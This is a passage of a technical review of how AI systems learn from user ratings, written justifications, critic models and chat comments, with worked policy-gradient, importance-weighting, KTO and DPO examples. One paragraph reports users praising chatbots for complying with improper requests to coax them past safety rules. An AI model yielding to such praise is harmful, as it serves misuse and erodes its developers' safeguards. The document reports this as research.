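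| What came with the answer | Agreed with correct answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Justification rating, correct answers | Justification rating, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 2.58 | 2.81 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.52 | 5.51 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 4.45 | 3.90 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.99 | 5.44 |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong, while sources helped them accept correct answers and reject wrong ones. Agreement with wrong answers was so high to begin with because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. The justification ratings are more worrying for anyone who plans to train on user ratings. Without sources, participants rated explanations of wrong answers as highly as explanations of correct ones, so training on those ratings would not have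 taught a system to explain only what is true.

Some explanations contained contradictions that revealed the error. In one, Theta claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and South America's at about 430 million. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves like this, and participants were less likely to follow them than the consistent ones.

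Palod and colleagues had high-school graduates judge an AI's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong. An explanation that argued for the answer raised acceptance of correct answers from 60.4% to 74.0%, and of wrong answers from 54.2% to 58.0%. Arguments both for and against the answer raised acceptance of correct answers to 67.7% and lowered acceptance of wrong ones to 46.9%. Each condition had only 25 people, who each judged four wrong answers, so the differences on wrong answers are about four and seven judgments out of 100.

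The paper's conclusion that explanations increase "false trust" does not fit its own definition of the term, which is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. That share was 47.3% for people who saw no explanation, 43.9% for those who saw one-sided explanations, and 40.9% for those who saw two-sided ones. One-sided explanations led people to accept more correct answers and more wrong ones, but most of the extra answers they accepted were correct.

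Explanations can also help much more than this. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested them on questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. People who saw only the AI's prediction were right 48.5% of the time. Those who also saw an explanation written by a language model were right 72.5% of the time, better than the AI alone (60%). They also overruled wrong predictions more often than any other group, though still less than half the time. The explanations may have helped because an LSAT question usually contains everything needed to check an argument about it, whereas a fact such as the population of Brazil can't be checked by reasoning. FeedbackQA is more like the LSAT in this respect because the passage is on the screen, so its explanations may have been useful even though the human test could not show it.

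In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested which parts of an explanation help raters. Paid raters checked individual sentences from Gemini models' answers with help from an AI fact-checker, and different groups saw different parts of its output. The main comparison covered 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence and was less accurate than unaided raters.

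When the fact-checker was right, raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were correct 86% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When it was wrong, the same material made them significantly less accurate than unaided raters. Raters who saw only search results and quoted evidence improved less when the fact-checker was right (79.3%), but they were no less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). Seeing a case for each verdict had no significant effect, whether the fact-checker was right or wrong, which is a reason for caution about the two-sided explanations in Palod and colleagues' study.

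In a later round, when the raters had more practice, evidence alone no longer helped, and the full output with verdicts and confidence scores lowered their accuracy. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which could defeat the purpose of having people check it.

These results suggest that a model trained on written justifications should keep the summaries of content and drop the verdict. A note that the passage covers precautions for staff and does not mention students gives the reader something to check, unlike "This answer is bad." Li and colleagues did not test explanations without the verdict.

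Training on people's preferences may make explanations less useful. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) followed two small language models through successive stages of training. Other language models rated whether each answer was correct, with and without its justification. When they saw only the answers, these raters missed some of the errors that one of the models, Tulu 3.1, made on school arithmetic problems. Adding the justification let them catch 71.7% of these missed errors before preference training, but only 60.2% after it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes all answers more fluent and so removes signs of a mistake.

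The researchers also tested 19 students, who judged 83.6% of maths answers correctly without a justification and 80.9% with one. The justifications therefore made little difference, changing the total by about four judgments out of 152. Rewording the justifications or adding expressions of confidence did not help the language-model raters, but new information did, such as a comparison with the model's other attempts at the same problem or the result of an outside fact-check.

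### Models trained to criticise answers

Criticism can also go to another model, which uses it to revise the answer. In *Shepherd*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) at Meta trained an early critic model of the same name on comments from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and 16 Reddit forums. Unlike FeedbackQA's justifications, these comments came from unpaid people responding to answers on subjects they cared about.

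Much of the material was unusable, so the researchers kept only comments that contained phrases such as "incorrect" or "beg to differ", or that had led the answerer to edit the answer. A comment that called an answer wrong also needed more net votes than the answer. Some noise remained. In one training example, the commenter correctly disputes a claim about Internet Explorer, then asks someone to kill the browser. The researchers also added 1,317 examples by paid experts, who could see the correct answer as they wrote.

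Although Shepherd was a small model, human evaluators rated its critiques about as highly as those of the ChatGPT of the time. The rating scale had the same weakness as the FeedbackQA test, because a critique with a correct verdict on the answer scored at least 4 out of 7 even if it gave no useful reasons.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA collected written feedback on a larger scale for *HelpSteer3*. More than 7,000 paid annotators commented on answers to real users' prompts. Each comment had to start with a verdict, from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful". Three to five people commented on each answer, and the researchers kept the three comments whose verdicts agreed most, because outliers tended to be mistaken. Other annotators then rewrote some of the answers to follow the comments.

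The researchers used this data to train one model to write feedback and another to edit answers. With a third model writing the first drafts, the system scored 92.7 in March 2025 on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult open-ended prompts, slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1 at 92.3. Feedback that opens with a verdict does less harm here, because the editing model has to improve the answer rather than decide whether to believe it. The researchers also had to teach the editing model not to return the draft unchanged, which it had learned to do because human editors leave most words alone.

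More recent critics learn from the results of their criticism. *Critique-RL* (2025) trains a separate critic by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and training favours those that earn a high reward. It rewards both correct verdicts and helpful feedback. *ProCrit* (2026), which detects sarcasm in posts that combine images and text, passes the critic's feedback to a second model that stays fixed during training. The critic earns part of its reward only if the second model's revision is measurably better, so generic advice does not earn that part. *ReCrit* (2026) bases the reward on how a scientific answer changes after criticism, so it distinguishes correcting a mistake from abandoning a correct answer. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026), a model revises its answer once after outside feedback and once after its own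 critique, and the quality of both revisions counts towards the reward.

Basing the reward on the revised answer tests whether criticism is useful without asking anyone if it was convincing. But the developer needs a way to check the revised answer, which is easy for exam problems with known solutions and much harder for most questions users ask.

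## How does a system learn when it sees a rating only for the answer it gave?

Developers can also use ratings to retrain the answering model itself, so that it gives well-rated answers more often. Each rating covers only the answer the user saw, not the many others the model could have given. Researchers tested the main methods on question answering between 2018 and 2023, mostly with small models that select a span of text. The mathematics still applies to larger models, but the accuracy figures from that period are out of date.

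### From a rating to an update

Campos, Cho and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Conversational Question Answering Systems after Deployment using Feedback-Weighted Learning*, illustrate the task with a passage about Aconcagua, a mountain 6,961 metres high in a range 7,000 km long and 200 to 700 km wide. Suppose a user asks how long the range is. The model gives "6,961 m" a probability of 0.5, "200 to 700 km" 0.3 and "7,000 km" 0.2. A thumbs up counts as a reward of 1 and a thumbs down as 0. The developer wants to increase the expected reward:

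expected reward = sum over all answers A of P(A) × reward(A)

To do so, the developer works out how the expected reward changes with each of the model's parameters (its gradient) and moves the parameters a small step in the direction that increases it:

gradient of expected reward = sum over all answers A of reward(A) × gradient of P(A)

This formula needs the reward of every answer, including those that nobody saw. However, the gradient of ln P(A) is the gradient of P(A) divided by P(A), so the formula can also take this form:

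gradient of expected reward = sum over all answers A of P(A) × reward(A) × gradient of ln P(A)

The sum is now an average in which each answer is weighted by the model's probability of giving it. If the system samples its answers from these probabilities, the developer can estimate the average from the rated answers alone. This method is called the policy gradient.

With rewards of 0 and 1, a thumbs down would change nothing. Developers therefore usually subtract a baseline, such as the average reward so far:

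update = step size × (reward − baseline) × gradient of ln P(shown answer)

The baseline does not change the average update, because the probabilities of all the answers add up to 1 and so the terms it introduces cancel out. A good baseline also makes individual updates vary less. If 70% of ratings are thumbs up, the baseline is 0.7, so a thumbs up counts as +0.3 and a thumbs down as −0.7.

### What a thumbs down leaves open

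Suppose the system shows "6,961 m" and the user clicks thumbs down. For simplicity, assume the model's only parameters are the three scores that go into the softmax function, and the step size is 1. The update lowers the score of the shown answer by 0.7 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.35 and raises the score of each other answer by 0.7 times that answer's probability.

| Answer | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
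|---|---|---|---|
| 6,961 m (shown) | 0.50 | −0.35 | 0.37 |
| 200 to 700 km | 0.30 | +0.21 | 0.39 |
| 7,000 km (correct) | 0.20 | +0.14 | 0.24 |

The model now ranks another wrong answer first. The user expressed no opinion on that answer, and it gained more probability than the correct answer only because it started with more.

A passage of 800 tokens (words or parts of words) contains about 320,000 spans that could be the answer. A thumbs down rules out one of them, whereas an honest thumbs up identifies the correct span if there is only one.

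To find out whether another answer is better, the system has to show it to someone. Researchers call this exploration. *Multi-Source Test-Time Adaptation as Dueling Bandits for Extractive Question Answering* (2023) applies it to choosing between several question-answering models, using simulated ratings. The system picks the model with the highest total of average reward and a bonus, √(2 ln N / n), where N is the number of questions so far and n is the number that model has answered. After 420 questions, a model that has averaged 0.60 over 400 answers gets a total of 0.77. A model that has averaged 0.50 over only 20 answers gets 1.28, so it answers next.

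Exploration, which means showing some users answers that the system ranks lower, does not always speed up learning. In *Simulating Bandit Learning from User Feedback for Extractive Question Answering*, Gao, Choi and Artzi (2022) compared random selection with always showing the top answer. They measured F1, which scores word overlap between the system's answer and the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, always showing the top answer reached 80.0 and random selection reached 73.6. They suggest that random selection does poorly because there are so many possible spans of text to choose from.

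### Learning from old logs

Developers often collect ratings for a while and then train on the whole log. The old model chose the logged answers, so the log contains too many of its favourites and too few of the answers that the new model would give. Importance weighting corrects for this by multiplying each reward by a weight:

weight = P(answer) under the new model / P(answer) under the old model

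Suppose the old model showed one answer with probability 0.2 and the new model would show it with probability 0.5. Its weight is 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. The only other answer goes from 0.8 to 0.5, so its weight is 0.625. In a log of 1,000 ratings, users saw the first answer 200 times and liked it 180 times, and saw the second 800 times and liked it 400 times, so the old model's average reward was 0.58. The estimate for the new model is (180 × 2.5 + 400 × 0.625) / 1,000 = 0.70. This is correct because the new model would show each answer half the time, and users like them 90% and 50% of the time.

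The weights make the estimate unstable when the old model rarely showed an answer that the new model favours. Suppose the old model gave the first answer with a probability of 0.001, so its weight is 500, and everyone who sees it likes it. The true average for the new model is 0.75. If the answer appears once in the 1,000 ratings, the estimate is about 0.75. If it never appears, which happens 37% of the time, the estimate is 0.25. If it appears twice, the estimate is 1.25, which is impossible for an average of zeros and ones.

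One remedy is to cap the weights. Gao and colleagues capped them at 1, so a weight of 2.5 would become 1. The cap prevents any single rating from dominating, but it biases the estimates. In the example with 200 and 800 displays, it would lower the estimate from 0.70 to 0.43.

Another remedy is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of ratings. In the example with the rare answer, the three estimates become 0.50, 0.75 and 0.83 instead of 0.25, 0.75 and 1.25. Some bias remains, but it shrinks as the log grows.

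Campos and colleagues based their method, feedback-weighted learning, on this second remedy. The system samples several answers to each question and gives each a weight that depends on its rating divided by its probability of being sampled. Training then raises the log-probability of the answers in proportion to their weights. To prevent extreme weights, the system samples from a mixture of the model's probabilities (97%) and a uniform distribution over all options (3%).

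The researchers tested the method on QuAC, a set of conversations about people with Wikipedia pages. A BERT model trained on 10% of the conversations answered the questions in the other 90%. The researchers simulated the ratings by marking an answer correct if it exactly matched the known answer. Training on these ratings raised F1 from 49.03 to 53.07, about two thirds of the gain from training on the correct answers (55.10). They also tried the QuAC model on questions about cooking, films and travel, where feedback improved F1 by 6.4 to 11.6 points. On films and travel, feedback worked as well as training on the correct answers.

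The system needed ratings of 50 sampled answers to every question on each pass through the data, far more than real users are likely to provide. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that collecting these ratings would require different users to ask the same question, and that their simulated users never made a mistake.

The method also depends on the model getting some answers right. In the printed formula, the weights for a question add up to 1 even if all the sampled answers are wrong, so training would then raise the probability of wrong answers.

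### When the log contains only top answers

Importance weighting works only if the old model had some chance of showing each answer. Many systems always show their top answer, so every other answer has zero probability of being shown. Their logs contain no ratings of the alternatives, and reweighting cannot supply them.

Lawrence and Riezler (2018), in *Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback*, describe a problem with training the new model to maximise the total of reward × P(logged answer). Suppose the log contains answers to two different questions, with rewards of 1 and 0.2. The model can increase the total by making both answers more likely, even though the second is poor. Dividing the total by the sum of the two probabilities removes this incentive. If both probabilities are 1, the result is 1.2 / 2 = 0.6, but if the probability of the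 poor answer drops to 0, the result rises to 1 / 1 = 1.

The divisor depends on the whole log, but neural networks train on small batches. Lawrence and Riezler therefore calculated the divisor periodically, from a slightly outdated version of the model, and used that value for the following batches.

Their system turned questions about places into database queries for OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers maintain. Few users could tell whether its answer to "How many hotels are there in Paris?" was right, since the map lists 951. If the system had counted restaurants by mistake, the answer would still look plausible. The researchers converted each query into short statements, such as that the town was Paris and the places were hotels, and asked people to mark each statement right or wrong.

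Nine recruits checked the queries for 1,000 questions, of which 995 were usable. One person checked each query, taking 16.4 seconds on average and under 10 seconds in 728 cases. They marked 531 queries as entirely correct. The researchers traced each statement back to the parts of the query that had produced it, so the system could also learn from the correct parts of the other 464.

*Counterfactual Learning from Human Proofreading Feedback for Semantic Parsing* (Lawrence and Riezler, 2018) compared ways of using these ratings, then repeated the comparison with simulated ratings of 22,765 queries. F1 here combines the share of all questions that the system answered correctly with the share of its answers that were correct.

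| Training method | F1 with human ratings | F1 with simulated ratings |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 57.45 | 57.45 |
| Train only on fully correct queries | 57.79 | 63.22 |
| Maximise reward × probability | 58.04 | 61.80 |
| Reward correct parts separately | 58.11 | 63.85 |
| Reward correct parts and divide over the whole log | 58.44 | 64.41 |

The best method gained 0.99 points from the human ratings, a small but statistically significant improvement. With 23 times as many ratings, all of them accurate, it gained 6.96 points. (The paper's text gives 7.45, which does not match its table.) In the larger test, training only on the fully correct queries, as ordinary examples, achieved most of the gain. This may be enough for developers with plenty of positive ratings, although it discards everything users could report about partly correct answers.

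### When learning from ratings fails

Gao and colleagues tested a simpler method on six sets of questions. They trained a model on 64, 256 or 1,024 examples with known answers, then updated it using one simulated rating per question. An answer that exactly matched the known one earned a reward of 1 and any other answer earned −0.1, with no baseline subtracted. A thumbs down so had a tenth of the weight of a thumbs up, though other values worked about as well. The table shows F1 before and after feedback for the smallest and largest starting sets.

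| Question set | 64 examples: before | 64 examples: after | 1,024 examples: before | 1,024 examples: after | Trained on all known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 18.0 | 81.6 | 78.0 | 85.2 | 92.3 |
| HotpotQA | 24.8 | 67.5 | 66.2 | 70.5 | 80.0 |
| Natural Questions | 21.8 | 61.8 | 61.8 | 67.9 | 81.2 |
| NewsQA | 20.6 | 1.1 | 55.1 | 56.3 | 71.0 |
| TriviaQA | 16.2 | 17.5 | 34.2 | 62.1 | 78.6 |
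| SearchQA | 34.4 | 3.1 | 65.0 | 70.3 | 83.8 |

When models were first trained on 64 examples, feedback more than quadrupled F1 on SQuAD but ruined the models for NewsQA and SearchQA. When they were first trained on 1,024, feedback improved results on all six datasets. The starting score alone does not explain the failures, because SearchQA began higher than SQuAD. Gao and colleagues suspect the cause was errors in the known answers, which also determined the ratings. An automatic process had matched the questions in TriviaQA and SearchQA to web pages, and human readers scored only 69.4 on NewsQA.

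The results also depended on which starting examples happened to be chosen. When the researchers repeated the experiment with five different sets of 64 examples, four of the five HotpotQA models improved as before, but nearly all the TriviaQA models collapsed, with an average F1 of 7.3.

The researchers also reversed some of the ratings at random. Reversing 8% did little harm where learning had worked without errors, but reversing 20% could make learning fail on SQuAD when the model had started from 64 examples. Errors do more damage to a weak model because a larger share of its thumbs up are undeserved. If 20% of ratings are reversed, a model that gets 10 of 100 answers right receives 8 deserved thumbs up and 18 undeserved ones, while a model that gets 80 right receives 64 deserved and 4 undeserved. Gao and colleagues add that real users' errors are probably more systematic than random reversals.

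Training on a log in three passes, instead of updating after each batch of ratings, slightly improved results that were already good but made poor ones much worse. With 1,024 starting examples, F1 on SQuAD rose to 86.5, but on SearchQA it fell to 4.1, from 65.0 before feedback.

Feedback often helped a model adapt to a new subject. The researchers fully trained a model on one set of questions, then trained it on ratings of its answers to another. F1 improved by more than 2 points in 22 of 30 combinations. For a model trained on TriviaQA, F1 on HotpotQA rose from 0.2 to 73, and the researchers repeated this with other starting models to make sure it was not due to chance. But for a model trained on SQuAD, F1 on SearchQA fell from 23.5 to 4.2. The ratings there were unreliable, and the questions were unlike its original training questions.

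Gao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Continually Improving Extractive QA via Human Feedback*, used ratings from people instead of simulated ones. Over repeated rounds, people rated the system's answers and the researchers retrained it, and its answers improved. This is better evidence than a simulation that ratings can improve the answers, because people's ratings contain mistakes that ratings simulated by exact match with a known answer do not. Repeated rounds also produce ratings of the improved model's new mistakes, which a single log from the old model can't provide.

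### Training large language models on single ratings

Developers commonly train large language models on pairs of answers. In direct preference optimization (DPO), for example, someone chooses the better of two answers, and training makes it more likely relative to the other. A user who sees one answer and clicks thumbs up or thumbs down doesn't provide a pair. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that needs only a label of "desirable" or "undesirable" for each answer.

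KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge uncertain outcomes. People compare an outcome with a reference point, and losses affect them more than gains of the same size. KTO applies this idea to changes in an answer's probability. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model and calculates an implied reward:

implied reward = ln [P(answer) under the new model / P(answer) under the frozen model]

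The reference point is the KL divergence between the new model and the frozen one, which measures how far the model has moved overall. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024), which applies KTO to image generators, averages it over all the prompts in the dataset. Subtracting the reference point from the implied reward gives the answer's relative gain, and its value depends on the user's rating:

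value after a thumbs up = λ₁ × σ(β × gain)

value after a thumbs down = λ₂ × σ(−β × gain)

Here σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a number between 0 and 1. The developer chooses β, which controls how quickly the value levels off, and the two λs, which set how much each kind of rating counts. Training increases the average value, which makes liked answers more likely and disliked ones less likely.

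Suppose training has raised an answer's probability from 0.10 to 0.20, the reference point is 0.20, and β and both λs are 1. The implied reward is ln 2 = 0.69 and the gain is 0.49. The value is 0.62 if the user liked the answer and 0.38 if they did not.

The logistic function is steepest near zero, so ratings have the most influence on answers close to the reference point. At a gain of 3, a rating has about a fifth of the influence it has at a gain of 0.49. A thumbs down therefore has little effect on an answer that training has strongly reinforced. This limits the damage from mistaken clicks, but it also means that a justified thumbs down does little to correct a strongly reinforced mistake.

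Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or exceeded DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. It also matched DPO with up to 90% fewer desirable examples, which is useful for products whose users give far more of one rating than the other. *MR-Align* (2025) uses KTO to improve the factual accuracy of models that reason before answering, and describes it as handling unequal numbers of good and bad labels well.

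The researchers also tested an even simpler method. They gave preferred answers a reward of +1 and rejected ones −1, then trained with a version of PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the model. This method performed as well as DPO on every model they compared except the largest, which had 30 billion parameters, but its results depended heavily on the training settings.

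The comparison between KTO and DPO does not show how well KTO works with users' clicks. The researchers made the single-answer labels by splitting pairs, so the labels came from people who had compared two answers. They report that taking labels from pairs does not explain KTO's success, but a user who sees only one answer may approve of it without knowing that a better one exists. GPT-4 and human judges also assessed many of the open-ended answers, which could not be scored by exact match.

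Developers can also train a reward model on users' reactions first, as Meta did with "Love" reactions to a chat assistant. The answering model can then generate several answers to the same question, and the reward model predicts a rating for each, including answers no user has seen. Unreliable reactions will make these predictions unreliable.

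## Do users' comments carry more than a thumbs up or down?

If a system gives "6,961 m" as the length of Aconcagua's mountain range, a thumbs down shows only that the answer is wrong. A comment such as "that's the height, I asked about the length" also explains why, and a language model that reads it can probably find the right figure in the passage. Comments like this should be better training data than clicks, but researchers disagree about whether training on users' comments improves models and whether the usual tests would show it.

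### Early comparisons

Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, built a chatbot for small talk that asked for a comment when a conversation went badly. A classifier estimated the user's satisfaction from each message they sent. If the estimate was too low, the bot wrote "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" and stored the reply.

Crowdworkers played the users. In a sample of 200 comments, 53% were lines the bot could have used verbatim, such as "my favorite food is pizza". Another 24.5% contained a usable line within a longer suggestion, 14.5% were instructions and 8% offered several options. The researchers used the comments without cleaning them up, training the bot to predict the comment it was about to receive alongside its main task of choosing the next line of a conversation.

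In the test, the bot had to pick the real next line of a conversation from 20 candidates. After training on 20,000 examples from conversations between people, it was right 30.3% of the time. Adding 60,000 comments raised this to 37.8%, while adding 60,000 ordinary messages from satisfied users raised it to 35.4%. The comments probably helped more because each one concerned a mistake the bot had made. When the bot already had 131,000 examples from conversations between people, the same comments added only 1.1 percentage points.

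Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022) compared comments with ratings directly in *Learning New Skills after Deployment*. Crowdworkers gave tasks, such as finding recipes for healthy food, to chatbots that could search the internet. They marked each reply as satisfactory or not. If it was not, they wrote what was wrong and chose where the fault lay. They then wrote a better search query if the bot's was poor, marked the relevant part of a useful search result if the bot had overlooked it, or wrote a better reply for other faults.

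The researchers trained two bots on different parts of this feedback, and crowdworkers then judged the new replies. For ratings, the table shows the best method tested.

| Feedback used in training | Good replies, BlenderBot 2 | Good replies, SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Free-text comments | 37.0% | 51.3% |
| Ratings (satisfactory or not) | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| Better replies written by users | 40.3% | 52.2% |
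| Corrections to each step | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| Corrections to each step, plus ratings | 47.0% | 59.1% |

Xu and colleagues found that free-text comments helped least, but they trained on comments and ratings in different ways. They used the ratings to train a classifier that steered the bot away from unsatisfactory replies word by word. With the comments, they trained the bot to reproduce the text, as Hancock and colleagues had done. A bot can learn to write "you should have mentioned the price" without learning to mention the price. Xu and colleagues left open the possibility that a better method would make comments more useful.

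The corrections to each step worked well because they showed which part of the system had failed, but they took the most effort. Xu and colleagues warn that unpaid users might stop using a product if they had to give so much detail, and suggest that ratings or free text may suit a public product better.

### Turning a comment into training data

Current language models can usually work out what a comment is asking for. Developers can use this ability in several ways:

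- A classifier labels the comment as praise or a complaint, and the developer trains on the label as if it were a click. This is simple, but it throws away the reason.
- A language model reads the question, the rejected answer and the comment, and writes a revised answer, such as "about 7,000 km". The developer then trains the system to give this answer to the original question, without the comment.
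- The revised answer and the original form a preference pair, with the revised one marked as better. The developer can then train on the pair with direct preference optimization (DPO).

DPO uses the same implied reward as KTO, the logarithm of how much an answer's probability has changed since training began. For each pair, training increases the logarithm of this value:

σ(β × (implied reward of revised answer − implied reward of original answer))

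Suppose training has raised the probability of "about 7,000 km" from 0.10 to 0.20 and lowered that of "6,961 m" from 0.50 to 0.40. The implied rewards are 0.69 and −0.22, a difference of 0.92. With β set to 1, the value is 0.71, up from 0.50 before training. Unlike the thumbs down in the earlier example, the pair specifies which answer should gain probability, which is an advantage only if the revised answer is better.

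### What users write in real conversations

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two public collections of conversations. WildChat comes from people who received free access to OpenAI's GPT models in exchange for sharing their logs, and LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a site where visitors try and compare models. In 109 conversations, they labelled every user message after the first. They distinguished praise from four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, saying the answer is wrong without correcting it, saying it is wrong and correcting it, and asking for clarification.

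Feedback was common, though little of it was praise. In LMSYS, 43 of 74 second messages contained feedback, and in WildChat 30 of 34 did. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, found less in WildChat, where GPT-4o classified about 45% of messages after the first as praise, repeated requests or new attempts with feedback. They counted a substantially reworded request as a new request, whereas Liu and colleagues counted rephrasing as negative feedback.

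Finding feedback automatically proved difficult. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label the same conversations, it missed 64% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it marked as feedback were something else. Its overall accuracy was 41.6%, lower than the roughly 67% it would have scored by marking every message as feedback. Newer models may do much better.

The published accuracy figures also conflict. The paper reports 55.4% for sorting messages into praise, complaints and other, but a lower figure for the easier task of separating feedback of either kind from other messages. Merging praise and complaints into one class can only remove errors, so accuracy on the easier task should be at least as high. The researchers must have scored the two tasks differently, and neither figure is precise enough to rely on.

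Some of the praise would be harmful to train on. In both collections, requests that led to praise scored slightly higher on an automatic measure of toxicity than randomly chosen requests. The researchers read the conversations and found users praising models for complying with improper requests. Many of these users in LMSYS were using praise to encourage a model to break its safety rules. A developer who rewarded every praised answer would reinforce this compliance, even if none of these users meant to influence later training.

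### Mixed results from training

To test whether the content of complaints helps, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests where users had complained about the original answer. One version was given only the request, and the other was also given the rejected answer and the complaint. They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 conversations of each kind.

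GPT-4 scored the trained models on two benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 short questions, each with a follow-up. WildBench has longer requests from real users, and the researchers used 500 of them.

| Source of complaints and model trained | MT-Bench: complaint not used | MT-Bench: complaint used | WildBench: complaint not used | WildBench: complaint used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.65 | 24.47 |
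| LMSYS, Mistral | 5.87 | 5.86 | 48.97 | 41.47 |
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 | 27.97 | 23.38 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.66 | 31.80 |

Using the complaints raised three of the four MT-Bench scores but lowered all four WildBench scores. Vicuna ended up below the 26.0 it had scored on WildBench before any training. Liu and colleagues suggest that the questions explain the difference. WildBench requests are about five times as long as MT-Bench's and usually spell out what the user wants, so a model trained on answers that anticipate unstated wishes may follow them less closely.

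Poor detection of feedback could also explain the result. The 20,000 conversations were too many to label by hand, so the automatic labeller picked out the complaints. In the conversations that were fully labelled by hand, only 30% of the messages it marked as complaints were complaints. If the rate was similar in the training data, most of the messages it marked there were ordinary ones, such as a request for the next step of a task. In those cases, GPT-4o-mini would have put material from the user's second request into the answer to the first.

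The researchers also trained the models with KTO, using only whether a message was positive or negative. This barely changed Vicuna's MT-Bench score and lowered its WildBench score. Mistral improved clearly when trained on the WildChat logs, but much less on the LMSYS logs. These results don't allow a fair comparison between ratings and comments, because the models trained on rewritten answers also learned from GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model.

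Before any training, Liu and colleagues used a reward model to compare the two sets of rewritten answers. On LMSYS, the answers written with the complaint won 19% of comparisons when the reward model was given only the first request, and 48% when it was also given the complaint. On WildChat, the figures were 9% and 44%. Giving the reward model the complaint removed most of the disadvantage, but using complaints to rewrite answers still brought no overall gain.

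### Is the judge model at fault?

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that comments do help and that judge models overlook the improvement. To get answers with known faults, they started with answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 difficult requests, mainly about code, maths and logic. Gemini 3 Flash then wrote four faulty versions of each answer: one swapped a cause with its effect, one replaced a name or number, one reversed a logical condition, and one left out a crucial detail. For example, a database command for deleting inactive accounts might lose its condition and delete every account. Gemini also wrote a short comment, as a user might, on how to fix each fault.

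The researchers added 1,000 complaints from real conversations. A large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) revised each answer twice, once with the comment and once without. A third model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged the revisions. It first used the comment to judge whether each revision resolved the issue, then chose the better of the two revisions without seeing the comment. The last column of the table covers only the cases in which the revision made with the comment resolved the issue and the other did not.

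| Model and data | Resolved without comment | Resolved with comment | Judge chose the only revision that resolved the issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% of 205 |
| Small, planted errors | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% of 574 |
| Large, real complaints | 70% | 89% | 34% of 215 |
| Small, real complaints | 26% | 53% | 54% of 274 |

(For the small model on planted errors, the paper's tables give 49.2% and 80.8% instead of the 42.7% and 77.9% in its text. The gain is more than 30 points either way.)

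The researchers also varied how much information the comment gave. With a full correction, the small model fixed 80.8% of planted errors, compared with 65.9% when the comment only named the problem, 59.5% when it said only "wrong", and 49.2% with no comment. For the large model, the corresponding figures were 95.6%, 92.8%, 89.7% and 86.3%. A bare "wrong" carries about as much information as a thumbs down, and it produced roughly a third of the gain from a full correction. That proportion is approximate because the tests of the weaker comments used only 400 answers each. Still, the results are fairly direct evidence that comments carry information a click does not, at least when they are correct.

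Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that models have trouble judging corrections they could not make themselves. They had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of the small model's revisions, only one of which fixed the planted error. Gemini chose correctly in 87.7% of cases where it could fix the error itself without a comment, but in only 72.2% of cases where it had needed the comment. It also seemed to favour changes to tone and formatting, which were more common in revisions made without comments. Revisions made with comments more often changed the content.

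However, the judge can apparently spot most of these errors when little else differs between two answers, so "can not detect" is too strong. It misses many of them when the wording and layout differ too. In a separate check, Gemini 3.1 Pro compared o3's original answers with the faulty versions and chose the original at least 96.6% of the time for every type of error. Even if all its mistakes had fallen among the large model's 205 hard cases, it would still have chosen the original in more than three quarters of those. Yet it chose the corrected revision in only 54.6% of them.

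The evidence against the judge is weaker for real complaints. Nobody planted an error in these cases, so "resolved" only means that the revision did what the user asked in the comment, even if the user was mistaken. A model given the comment can follow it more easily than one without it. The judge had to choose without the comment, so its preference for an answer that kept to the original request may have been reasonable.

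The labels for these cases are also unreliable. When people checked whether a revision had resolved the issue, their agreement with the judge (measured by Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance) was 0.81 on planted errors but only 0.24 on real complaints. In many of the 215 and 274 real cases, the revision made with the comment may not have been the only good one, so the fact that the judge chose it 34% or 54% of the time doesn't show how often the judge was wrong. The annotators found it too hard to compare such long answers on so many subjects, so the researchers did not have people choose between the revisions.

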